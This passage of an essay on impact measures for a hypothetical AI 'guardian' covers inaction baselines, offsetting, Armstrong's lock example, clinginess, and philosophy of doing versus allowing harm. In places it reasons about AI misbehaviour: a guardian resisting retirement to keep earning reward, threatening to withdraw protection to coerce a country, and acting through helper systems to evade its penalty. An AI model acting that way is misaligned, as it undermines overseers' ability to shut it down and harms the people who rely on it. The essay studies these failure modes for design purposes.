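Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to inaction from the start as the baseline, so that the agent has a reason to clean up after itself. But this baseline also gives the agent a reason to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. Closing the door and returning the vase are both offsetting, which inaction from the start encourages and stepwise inaction does not. The designer therefore has to weigh penalizing delayed effects against the risk of unwanted offsetting. Using the starting state as the baseline avoids this trade-off, but it makes the agent interfere with other people, as in the sushi example.

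The proposed solution is to accept all offsetting in the penalty and put the wanted effects into the task objective. In the earlier example, the agent earned 50 points once for the rescue, so after penalties it had 18 points if it kept the vase safe and 44 if it put the vase back. Suppose it instead earns 4 points for every step in which the vase is whole, and still loses 2 points for each of those steps. Keeping the vase safe for the remaining 16 steps then earns 16 × (4 − 2) = 32 points, while putting it back earns only 3 × (4 − 2) = 6, because the vase breaks after three steps. The shopping robot still closes the door, because its task doesn't reward leaving it open.

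Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

- a reward large enough to prevent unwanted offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage that comes with the rewarded state;
- many tasks have no point of completion, and earn rewards here and there along the way;
- an agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. The last objection seems the most serious for a guardian. If it earns points for each year of peace, it loses them when it retires, yet Neyman's watchman must allow the major powers to retire it. An abstaining guardian has a different problem, because its only task is to avoid violating boundaries and it therefore has no objective that could include the wanted effects.

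Designers could also reset the baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for moving the vase off the belt, the new baseline is a safe vase, so putting it back counts as damage. This works when a job has a clear ending, but an agent that keeps the peace has to do so indefinitely.

The baseline of inaction from the start also becomes harder to calculate every year, and chance makes this worse. Suppose a visitor walks into a room and knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and leave the vase alone in the rest, so it needs to know which case it is in, and an average over both is not enough. A programmer can rerun a simulation with the same random numbers, but nobody can rerun ten years of history to learn whether a particular war would have broken out.

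A designer who wants people's reliance to count might compare each state with the one just before it. At the red light, hitting the pedestrian is a much larger change than braking. Likewise, people who have protection today would be worse off without it tomorrow, so the guardian would be penalized for withdrawing it. But they would also lose that protection if someone shut the guardian down, so this baseline, which gives reliance the most weight, may also give the guardian the strongest reason to resist retirement.

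### Paying for a lock

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. Armstrong shows in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* that attainable utility, which penalises changes in what an agent could achieve, makes agents inconsistent in this way. The problem arises whether the baseline is stepwise inaction, inaction from the start or the starting state.

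In a simplified version of his example, a robot's task is to press a blue button. Its designers measure its impact by a single auxiliary goal, pressing a red button, which is not part of the task. The goal is worth 0.9ⁿ when the red button is n steps away. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, so the baseline value stays at 0.9⁷, or 0.478, if the baseline is inaction from the start. The best route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one.

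| Step | Distance to red button | Value of auxiliary goal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.478 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.531 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.590 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.656 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.656 | 0.178 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.590 | 0.112 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.531 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.478 | 0 |

The penalties add up to 0.937. Suppose someone offers the robot a lock which ensures that, from anywhere on this route, it would need seven steps to reach the red button. With the lock, the auxiliary goal is always worth 0.478, so the penalty is always zero. The robot takes the same route with or without the lock, yet it would give up almost 0.937 points of reward for a lock that prevents only something it was never going to do. Anyone who offers such locks can therefore take reward from the robot without giving it anything useful.

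A commenter on the post suggests that this is sometimes harmless or even good, since the robot may get better at its task without becoming more powerful in general. The inconsistency arises because the penalty depends on what the robot could do. If the penalty depended only on facts about the world, such as whose boundaries someone has violated, the robot would gain nothing from the lock.

A guardian penalised only for violations therefore escapes this problem. But designers who add a penalty based on attainable utility to stop it from gaining power will bring the problem back. The guardian might then give up its ability to intercept missiles because it doesn't expect to need that ability. If it is wrong, the people who relied on it won't learn that it can't protect them until they are attacked.

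An agent can also change its effective baseline by setting up a helper system that acts on its behalf, because the helper can still act when the agent does nothing. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* observes that this in effect replaces stepwise inaction with ordinary inaction for the rest of the episode. After some years, a guardian would probably do most of its work through other systems, so its mandate would have to treat their actions as its own.

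### Clinginess and manipulation

Turner calls it "clinginess" when an AI also stops others from changing things. A clingy AI interferes with people's choices, and Turner thought this happened partly because the measure treats people as objects in the world, like the conveyor belt or the wind.

If the baseline is inaction, an AI isn't held responsible for what people would have done anyway, but it is held responsible for how they react to its actions. Suppose a robot moves a vase to where a man can reach it, and he decides to break it. He couldn't have done so if the robot had stayed still, so the robot is held responsible for his decision. Or suppose an AI deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. In the baseline nobody is alive, so everything people do afterwards is a departure from it. Even if only violations by people count, the AI is responsible for every later crime, which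 gives it a strong reason to police people closely.

Turner devised a comparison that leaves people's reactions out of the penalty. This removes the clinginess, but it lets the AI avoid penalties by getting people to do what it would be penalised for doing itself. Designers would want to penalise an AI that forces Hugh at gunpoint to break the vase, and to excuse one that moves the vase and leaves the decision to him. Turner came to doubt that any concise rule could separate the two cases without difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable, though he had worked on the problem only briefly. davidad's definition of piercing ran into the same difficulty with advertising.

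The trade-off may be milder than it looks. One reply to Turner was that an AI that is penalized for people's reactions need not try to keep everyone's behavior fixed, because doing so would itself be an enormous effect. It might instead avoid influencing people more than it has to. That is plausible for a household robot, which can do most of its work without anyone changing their plans, but less so for a guardian, whose existence alone changes what it makes sense for people to do.

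The most important reaction to a guardian is to rely on it. People disband armies, let police forces shrink and build on flood plains. If these reactions count against the guardian, it has a reason to stop people from relying on it, such as by making a peaceful country keep an army it no longer wants. If they don't count, the guardian may encourage people to depend on it and treat whatever follows as their own choice. It could then get almost anything it wanted from a country by threatening to stop defending it. The threat would be ordinary speech, so it would cross no boundary. Under stepwise inaction, the guardian could even carry out the threat without penalty, because it would only have to do nothing. The designers could object only if they held that withdrawing protection can be harmful.

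## Doing harm and allowing harm

Whether withdrawing protection can be harmful is part of an older question in moral philosophy about how doing harm differs from allowing it. If philosophers had a reliable way to distinguish the two, a guardian's designers could write it into the mandate and would not need to choose a null action.

Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, introduces the difference between doing and allowing harm with a mountain rescue. A rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die. Most people think she may drive on. In a second version, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards Charlie, which will crush him. Most people think she may not do this, although one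 man dies and two live in both versions. The doctrine of doing and allowing explains these judgments by holding that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. An abstaining mandate is an extreme form of the doctrine, because it forbids a guardian to do harm but permits it to allow any harm.

### Starting a sequence and letting it run

The modern debate began with the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she describes two ways of allowing something. An agent forbears to prevent it by not stopping a sequence of events already under way when they could, like someone who leaves a tap dripping. An agent enables it by removing an obstacle holding events back, like someone who pulls out a plug and lets the water flow. In later essays, which Woollard quotes, Foot contrasts these with two ways of doing harm, originating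 a harmful sequence and sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped.

Foot thought that we owe people non-interference more strictly than we owe them aid, which is why letting strangers starve in a distant country is not as bad as sending them poisoned food. She did not think that allowing harm is always less serious than doing it, since a man who lets his child starve may be guilty of murder. The line between doing and allowing is also not simply the line between moving and keeping still, since an actor can spoil a performance by staying at home.

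Foot's best-known example is the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer onto a track where five men are working or onto one where there is a single man. She compares him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge can avoid injuring anyone by refusing. The driver's case gives a guardian a rule to follow when every option counts as doing harm, which a strict rule of abstaining does not. But the guardian's designers must first know whether it is in the driver's position or the judge's. This can be hard to decide, because opening a floodgate, for example, looks very much like pulling out a plug, which Foot classes as allowing.

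In 1989, Warren Quinn objected that an agent can allow harm even when no threat exists beforehand. In his example, a man usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has let his neighbour die, although it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left. Woollard replies that it doesn't matter when the threat begins as long as it is "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour. This can't mean that the agent's behaviour makes no difference to the harm, since it nearly always does. Woollard admits that Foot's account is incomplete until someone explains what "appropriately independent" means. The gap is serious for a guardian that has managed a river for ten years, because by then very little along the river is independent of it.

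On Quinn's own account, an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. The rescue worker who passes Charlie is driving, but her failure to free him explains his death most directly, so she allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Quinn also extends the account to objects. Suppose you are on a train that is about to run over someone tied to the track, and you could stop it but don't because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks the train then acts for you and you kill the person. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded if somebody else had, you would only be allowing the death. A guardian acts mostly through machines, so under Quinn's account we would often have to know what it wanted from a machine before we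 could say whether it had done harm or allowed it.

The main objection is that Quinn doesn't say what an action is. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that we have to know this already to apply the account. Somebody could describe pushing the boulder as failing to leave it where it was. With people, we can usually rely on common sense, but it is little help in deciding whether a controller that sends "hold" to a floodgate once a second is acting every second or leaving things as they are.

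### Asking what would have happened

Other accounts try to avoid this difficulty by comparing the actual outcome with a hypothetical one. Shelly Kagan considered asking whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. Alan Donagan asked what would have happened if the agent had been unable to act at the time, for example because he was asleep. Kagan's test roughly corresponds to the baseline of never switching the AI on, and Donagan's to the null action. Philosophers have found faults in these accounts too.

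One of the counterexamples comes from Kagan, who wanted to discredit the distinction. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses, and his brother starves. Had the king never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By the test, the king therefore killed his brother, although he only let him die.

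A case by Frances Howard-Snyder is a problem for both tests. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while another, Baxter, waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died even if Sassan had fainted, and probably even if Sassan had never existed, so both tests imply that Sassan merely allowed the death. Woollard traces the mistake to the assumption that whoever does or allows harm must make a difference to whether it happens. davidad's definition of piercing relies on the same assumption, so two AIs that each wall in the same man on the same night both escape blame.

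Woollard suggests applying the existence test to the agent's conduct instead of to the harm. If Sassan had never existed, it would be false that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. If he had instead left the killing to Baxter, it would be true that he did not shoot, but that would also be true if he had never existed, so not shooting is a failure to act. By this test, sending a command is an action and silence is not. The test needs no estimate of what the river would have done without the guardian. But it brings back the problem of the wiring, since some gates stay shut without a signal and others need one.

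### Counting the options

Bennett avoids the null action. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) describes his test, which starts from the agent's behaviour space, meaning all the ways the agent could have moved at the time. We then look for the least informative fact about the agent's behaviour that completes an explanation of the harm. The agent made the harm happen if this fact rules out most of the space, and allowed it if the fact leaves most of the space open.

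If you go jogging while a man drowns nearby, you allow him to drown. The fact that you jogged explains his death, but it includes more detail than necessary. It is enough that you did not pull him out, which would have been true of nearly every way you could have moved. If you pour salt on a slug, however, you kill it, because very few of the ways you could have moved would have led to its death.

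Keeping still is one option among others, and it can be a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws you onto a woman's chest and you stay there, she will suffocate. Almost any movement would save her, so on Bennett's test you kill her by lying still. MacAskill and Mogensen agree that this doesn't look like merely letting her die, and they think you would have to move even if lying still would save five other people. Treating stillness as one more option is attractive for designers who can't agree on what "doing nothing" means for their system.

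But the test requires a way of counting options. Suppose a guardian controls a floodgate with ten commands, and opening the gate floods the houses downstream. On the first panel, one command opens the gate and the other nine keep it shut while running various checks. An engineer then installs a second panel, where nine commands open the gate to different widths, all wide enough to flood the houses, and one keeps it shut.

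| Control panel | Commands that open the gate | Share of options ruled out by "it opened the gate" | Verdict on the flood downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 10 | 9/10 | The guardian made it happen |
| Second | 9 of 10 | 1/10 | The guardian allowed it |

The gate, the water and the houses are the same in both rows. An engineer who wanted to let the guardian flood people could do so just by adding commands.

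Even if we count real movements of the gate and ignore the labels on a panel, the result can depend on how we measure those movements. Suppose the gate is a round opening of adjustable size, and the houses flood whenever its diameter is more than 60% of the maximum. If we measure the options by diameter, 40% of them cause a flood. If we measure them by area, which grows with the square of the diameter, 64% do, because flooding starts at 0.6², or 36%, of the maximum area. Opening the gate wide therefore counts as doing harm on the first measure and allowing it on the second. The same problem exists in principle for human bodies, but people have much the same limbs and joints, so rough counts will usually agree.

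Bennett's test also gives answers that seem wrong in some cases about people. Suppose Henry is in a sealed room where, if he keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Nearly any movement would prevent this, so the test counts Henry's stillness as killing, but most people would say he let Bill die. In another version, any movement will trip a motion detector and set off the bomb, and Henry waves an arm. Most of his other options would have had the same result, so the test implies that he merely allowed the death, although he plainly killed Bill. Bennett answered that someone who keeps still is nearly always allowing harm rather than doing it, and that people apply this rule of thumb where it doesn't hold. That may explain why people say Henry let Bill die in the first case, but it is still hard to accept that he merely allowed the death in the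 second.

MacAskill and Mogensen point out another odd result, which matters for any mandate that counts violations person by person. Suppose a guardian has four plans. The first floods the homes of Ann, Ben and Carla, and each of the other three floods a different pair of those homes. The guardian chooses the first. Ann's home would also have flooded under two of the other three plans, and the same is true of Ben's and Carla's. By Bennett's test, the guardian therefore allowed each flood, though it made it happen that all three homes flooded. On a person-by-person count, it has harmed no one, even though it chose the worst plan available.

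### Taking away a safety net

In the easy cases, an agent either pushes something at a victim or fails to help. Jeff McMahan discussed a harder kind of case in 1993, in which an agent takes protection away. A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has put a self-standing net below him. In one version, the man's enemy removes the net. In another, the firefighter moves it to catch two other people. McMahan thinks the enemy does harm and the firefighter only allows it, although both remove the net.

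Because the enemy's malice might be distorting our judgement, Woollard gives the agent the same motive in both cases. He wants to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. Woollard thinks it is permissible for him to take back his own net, which merely allows the man to die, but not to take a net that belongs to the man, which does harm.

| Account | The agent moves his own net | The agent moves the victim's net |
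|---|---|---|
| Foot, as most readers interpret her | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Quinn and Bennett | Does harm | Does harm |
| McMahan and Woollard | Allows harm | Does harm |

Under McMahan's rule, removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided it and it either needs more effort from him or is not yet in operation. The firefighter provided the net and the man has not landed in it yet, so moving it counts as allowing harm. On this rule, you also allow harm if you learn that your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a remote village and you phone to stop him. Opening the trapdoor under a man on a gallows also removes a barrier, but it is clearly killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McMahan's rule may wrongly treat this as allowing harm if the trapdoor belongs to the executioner.

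In her book, Woollard makes belonging central to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. She asks whether an unbroken series of suitable facts connects the agent's behaviour to the harm. Facts about what is present or happening normally qualify. Facts about an absence normally don't, but the absence of a barrier does if the barrier belonged to the victim. The review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) doubts that the account covers every clear case of doing harm.

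Some philosophers think it is a mistake to sort these cases into two groups. Matthew Hanser puts removing a barrier into a third category, preventing someone from being saved. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also place it in a third category, between the other two, so that an agent must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. Samuel Rickless instead treats all removals of safety nets as allowing harm. None of these positions is easy to hold consistently, because the trigger in many guns works by removing a barrier, and shooting someone is doing harm.

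### A guardian that switches itself off

Under McMahan's rule, a guardian that defends a country through its own constant work and then switches itself off merely allows whatever follows, because it provided the protection and the protection needed more effort from it. It would be doing harm if it had instead built a sea wall that stood by itself and then demolished it, or if it disabled air defences that the country had built for itself.

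Each of these verdicts is plausible, but together they create a bad incentive. A guardian that expects to leave one day and wants never to do harm has a reason to avoid building walls and to provide only protection that will fail once it leaves.

The objection about an AI that runs the whole economy, and stops once people can't live without it, has the same structure. On the day it stops, each account seems to find that it allows their deaths:

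- hunger takes its course, and the AI forbears to prevent it (Foot);
- its most direct contribution is a failure to act (Quinn);
- almost any other way it could have behaved that day would have left people unfed too (Bennett);
- it withdraws aid that it provided and would have to keep providing (McMahan).

Calling this "allowing" does not excuse it, since the father in Foot's example who starves his child also allows a death. But the father is guilty because he has a duty to feed the child, and an abstaining mandate gives the AI no such duty. One reply was that an AI that promises to support people has in effect given them something, so breaking the promise is theft. This reply works if there was a promise and the mandate counts a broken promise as a violation.

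Another answer is to look at the years before the AI stopped. Suppose it had taken or wrecked people's farms and power stations. People would then be starving partly because they no longer had their own barriers against hunger, and by Woollard's account the AI would be doing harm. If people had sold their farms willingly and forgotten how to run them, the AI would not be doing harm, even though the physical events on the last day could be identical.

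In recent work, the philosopher Jason Hanna argues that letting oneself do harm is neither ordinary doing nor ordinary allowing. Suppose a woman put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she says nothing, she lets her earlier act become a killing, rather than killing him by her silence. If she can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, she must warn him, though normally she should save the greater number. Yet she may not drive over an innocent person on a narrow path, even if that is the only way to reach him, and even if five people were about to drink the tea.

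A guardian that destroyed a country's defences two years ago, and can now stop the resulting invasion, is in a similar position. Under stepwise inaction, the guardian's past act does not count. Hanna's cases suggest that the guardian has a stronger duty to protect that country than others, but that this duty still does not permit it to sacrifice bystanders.

### The paralysis argument

Even if everyone agreed on which harms an agent does, a strong ban on doing harm might forbid too much. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that it forbids almost everything. If you drive to the supermarket for milk, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who will be in car accidents that would not otherwise have happened and will affect which other people are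 born. Over the centuries, your trip may cause a great many deaths and prevent about as many.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Almost any action causes many harms and benefits that nobody can foresee.
2. You have no more reason to expect such harms if you act than if you sit still, but if you sit still you merely allow them.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm.
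4. The reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them equally.
5. The reasons for doing good are not stronger than the reasons for letting equal good happen, or not by nearly as much.
6. The unforeseeable effects of an action matter more in total than the foreseeable ones.
7. So you should do as little as possible.

The fourth premise comes from cases like that of a driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide but may not run over someone on the path. Without the fifth, extra weight for the good you do might balance the extra weight of the harms you do, as Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) observe in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. MacAskill and Mogensen support the fifth premise with a case in which you can use a single vial of medicine to save one person, or leave it for somebody else who will save five. You should obviously leave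 it, even though you would not be the one saving the five.

Suppose 100 unforeseen harms and 100 unforeseen benefits will follow whether or not you go out for milk. Suppose also that each harm you do counts as −2, each harm you allow as −1, and each benefit as +1. Going out scores −200 + 100 = −100 because you do the harms, and sitting still scores −100 + 100 = 0 because you only allow them. The milk would have to be worth 100 large benefits to justify the trip.

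MacAskill and Mogensen do not recommend sitting still. They think the conclusion is absurd and that believers in the doctrine have to give something up. They answer several attempts to escape:

- James Lenman holds that unforeseeable effects are morally irrelevant. But if "unforeseeable" means that an effect's probability is below some fixed threshold, you could press a button with a chance just below it of killing a million people.
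- Perhaps you don't do harm when it comes about through other people's choices. But an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator is not innocent.
- Perhaps such a long chain of causes must contain a link that doesn't count. But if you press a button on a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, and know that it will kill a man in the front row, you kill him.
- Perhaps people who would not exist without your action can't be worse off because of it. But for centuries, most of the people they run over would have existed anyway.

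They are less sure that sitting still always counts as allowing harm, since the earthquake case shows that it need not. They reply that the alternative would hardly be better, because you might have to follow every impulse and never make a plan.

Their preferred way out is to aim your actions at improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, so that the expected benefits are as large as the unforeseen harms. Morality would then permit almost nothing else, which makes it extremely demanding. A boundary-only guardian could do this only by adopting humanity's future welfare as its goal, which the mandate was designed to avoid.

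### What paralysis does to a near-zero limit

Dalrymple's sample specification sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 and gives no credit for harms prevented, so it contains the asymmetry that the paralysis argument relies on.

MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably altered a conception if it changes 700,000 days of people's lives in any way. A guardian that runs the traffic lights in a city of a million people would pass that figure on its first day. According to American figures they also cite, a typical motorist is in three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Each new driver therefore has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being in a fatal accident, about a hundred times the permitted probability.

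If the world-model forecasts far enough ahead, a single changed birth could break the limit. Only the null action is sure to pass, so the guardian would be restricted to whatever the designers had labelled "do nothing". Shortening the forecast to a few weeks removes the effects of changed births, which is a point in favour of davidad's finite trajectories. The shorter forecast would still include accidents that new traffic lights cause this week, even if the lights prevent more accidents than they cause.

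In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach examines how to apply an absolute ban under risk. A ban that covers any chance of a violation forbids every act, while one that covers only acts that are certain to violate it forbids practically nothing. A fixed threshold in between gives different answers depending on how we divide up time. Suppose a guardian carries out a new plan every week, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a violation. Each plan is within Dalrymple's limit, but over ten years the chance of at least one violation is about 2.6%, which is far over the limit. Lee-Stronach argues that a ban can still give sensible guidance if it takes a less orthodox form. It might, for example, forbid any act that fails to minimise wrongdoing among the available options.

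Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a different repair. Unruh proposes that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's *ex ante* risk, meaning the risk a person faces as judged beforehand. Driving to the supermarket is as likely to save any given stranger in the distant future as to kill him, so it passes. A designer could rewrite the sample specification in this spirit, so that for every person v

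P( v is harmed under AIController ) − P( v is harmed under DoNothing ) ≤ ε

with ε some very small number. Traffic lights that change who has accidents, without making anyone more likely to have one, would then be acceptable. A commenter on *Mogensen and MacAskill, The Paralysis Argument* suspected that most believers in constraints would choose limits on foreseeable effects per person anyway.

This seems the most useful reply for a guardian, but it has a drawback. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow a case from Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an AI on board. The AI will run over a pedestrian whenever necessary to save a larger number of patients inside. Everybody in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance lowers everyone's risk. They think it would still be wrong for the town to use it, for the same reason that it is wrong for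 a human driver to run over one person to save five. The ambulance would be acceptable under the rewritten specification. That specification also still contains DoNothing, so it still needs a baseline.

### Does the distinction matter morally?

Some philosophers think the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight, wherever one draws the line. The most famous argument comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

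Quinn replied that the doctrine is about how much justification an act needs, which doesn't settle how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less reason to enter your home than an ordinary citizen does, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Even Kagan thought Rachels had drawn his conclusion too quickly, since a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may matter a great deal in another.

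Kagan argues against the distinction on the ground that every tempting way to draw it fails against counterexamples. Bennett thinks he has found a real distinction, based on whether many or few of your other options would have had the same bad result, but he argues that this can hardly matter morally. On his account, killing usually seems worse than failing to save because it is usually easy to avoid, since almost any other movement will do, while saving someone often takes a particular and demanding effort. When saving someone is as easy as not killing, Bennett finds no moral difference between killing and failing to save. If he is right, a powerful guardian has little excuse for standing by, because it could carry out many rescues as easily as it could refrain from an attack.

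Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky raise a worry about the intuitions behind the doctrine. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. The wording had changed the baseline from which people counted gains and losses. Kamm replies that the distinction between doing and allowing normally has a correct baseline, namely what would happen if the agent did not intervene. This may be good enough for a passer-by, but for a guardian we still need to explain what counts as not intervening.

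The best defence of the doctrine starts from a person's authority over his own body. Quinn imagines someone trapped on a road that others need to drive along. If they may kill him whenever they gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his body, which in effect belongs to the community. Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must come first, not why rights against harm should come before rights to aid.

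Woollard argues that a person's body and belongings are really his only if he is protected from two kinds of intrusion. A ban on doing harm protects him from other people damaging what is his, and permission to allow harm prevents their needs from giving them a claim to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kamm has considered how such reasoning applies to machines. A machine can violate a victim's status just as a person can, so reasons that concern the victim also apply to machines. Reasons that concern the agent's own point of view may not apply if the machine has no experiences.

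Woollard's defence therefore seems to support an abstaining mandate's ban on doing harm, but not its permission to allow harm. People need protection from a guardian's interference as much as from anyone else's. But the permission to allow harm exists so that an agent's body and property are not at the disposal of anyone who needs them, and a guardian may have neither. Even the ban on doing harm requires someone to decide what belongs to the victim. His body does, but it is less clear whether his house on the flood plain or the protection he has come to rely on does.

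## Baselines set by entitlement, agreement or permission

If no baseline is neutral, a guardian's designers can at least choose one openly and give their reasons. They might compare the guardian's conduct with what people are owed, what the affected parties have agreed to, or what an authority has permitted.

### Threats, offers and what people are owed

A moralised baseline is defined by what people are owed, not by what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers have used such baselines mostly to tell threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make a person worse off if he refuses, and an offer is one to make him better off if he accepts. To tell which one a proposal is, we need to know what to compare his situation with.

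Nozick discussed two candidate baselines in a 1969 article, the course of events that people normally expect and the one that morality requires. They usually give the same result. A pedestrian expects not to be shot, and morality forbids shooting him, so "your money or your life" is a threat by either standard. Kiener's *Coercion* retells Nozick's best-known example in which the two conflict. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is not to be beaten or enslaved at all.

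Nozick's rule was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline, so the slave owner is making a threat. Critics objected to letting a subjective preference set the baseline. The rule is also a poor fit for a boundary-only mandate, which was supposed to work without information about what people want.

Suppose a guardian has defended a country free of charge for ten years, and now demands an island in return for continuing. Compared with the last ten years, this is a threat. But worse terms than before are not always a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the proposer's own contribution. Without the guardian's contribution, the country now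 has no defence, so the demand becomes an offer. If the subtraction goes back ten years, though, the country would still have its own army, and the demand looks like a threat again.

David Zimmerman added that even an offer can coerce if the person making it prevents the recipient from getting something better. His example is an employer who offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. Neyman's watchman would be in much the same position, since it stops countries from building a rival superintelligence that could protect them instead.

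Under Alan Wertheimer's theory, the best-known moralised account of coercion, a proposal is coercive only if it is wrong and the victim is entitled to give in to it. A man is entitled to damage a car to save his arm, for example, but not to kill somebody to save his flowers. The requirement that the proposal be wrong explains why "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" is not, although the worker stands to lose the same job. A guardian that has to check whether a patient agreed freely to an operation would need to draw such distinctions.

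Some theorists define coercion without appealing to morality. According to Kiener, they often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid, and that doing so may require a value judgement. Scott Anderson drops the baseline as well. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he contrasts accounts based on how the victim's situation changes with accounts based on the coercer. His own test for coercion is whether one party uses a large difference in power to constrain or alter what the other can do. The guardian's demand for the island would count as coercion under this test. But a guardian is so much more powerful than everyone else that nearly anything it does to influence people might count too.

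### How anyone comes to own anything

A moralised baseline that covers land or houses needs an account of how people came to own them. John Locke held that a person can acquire unowned land by working it, provided that he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick adopted a weaker version of this Lockean proviso, under which taking something must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. A man therefore may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. A researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because other people are no worse off than if he had never made it. davidad reached the same conclusion about the withheld cure.

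Nozick conceded that the choice of baseline for the proviso needed more investigation than he could give it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pursued the question in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). Suppose two people, Dora and Emil, live beside an unowned field. It yields 20 sacks of grain a year if both use it freely, and 30 if someone organises the work.

| Arrangement | Dora's sacks | Emil's sacks |
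|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the field | 10 | 10 |
| Dora takes it and hires Emil | 19 | 11 |
| Emil takes it and hires Dora | 11 | 19 |
| They own it together | 15 | 15 |

If Dora takes the field, she satisfies Nozick's proviso, because Emil gets 11 sacks instead of the 10 he would get if nobody owned it. He would get 15 under joint ownership and 19 if he took the field himself. The proviso favours whoever moves first, because its only baseline is the unowned field.

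Space is the largest supply of unowned resources left. The first settler on one planet among billions leaves enough and as good for everyone else. A country with self-replicating probes might leave nothing, yet it could satisfy Nozick's version of the proviso at every step if nobody else could have reached those planets anyway. Nozick's proviso does not require anyone's agreement. Neyman rejects early claims to space on the separate grounds that today's powers cannot speak for future people and do not know how much they would be giving away.

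### Existing property as a starting point

Designers could ignore history and tell the guardian to protect property as it now stands. In a 1923 essay, which Zwolinski reconstructs in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), the law professor Robert Hale argued that such a starting point is not neutral. Property is a right to exclude other people, and the state enforces it. If a homeless man tries to sleep in an empty factory, the police will remove him. A law that gave somebody else control of the factory would therefore transfer a power that the state was already enforcing, rather than introduce force into a free arrangement.

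Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about American courts in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours as an interference with freedom of contract. Sunstein argued that the judges saw the limit as an intervention only because they treated the existing distribution of wealth and rights as natural, although the law had helped to create it.

A guardian that protects fences would be doing what Hale's police do. If it removed the homeless man, it would be using force against someone who had hurt no one. Its designers could call this "not intervening" only if they had already accepted the factory owner's title.

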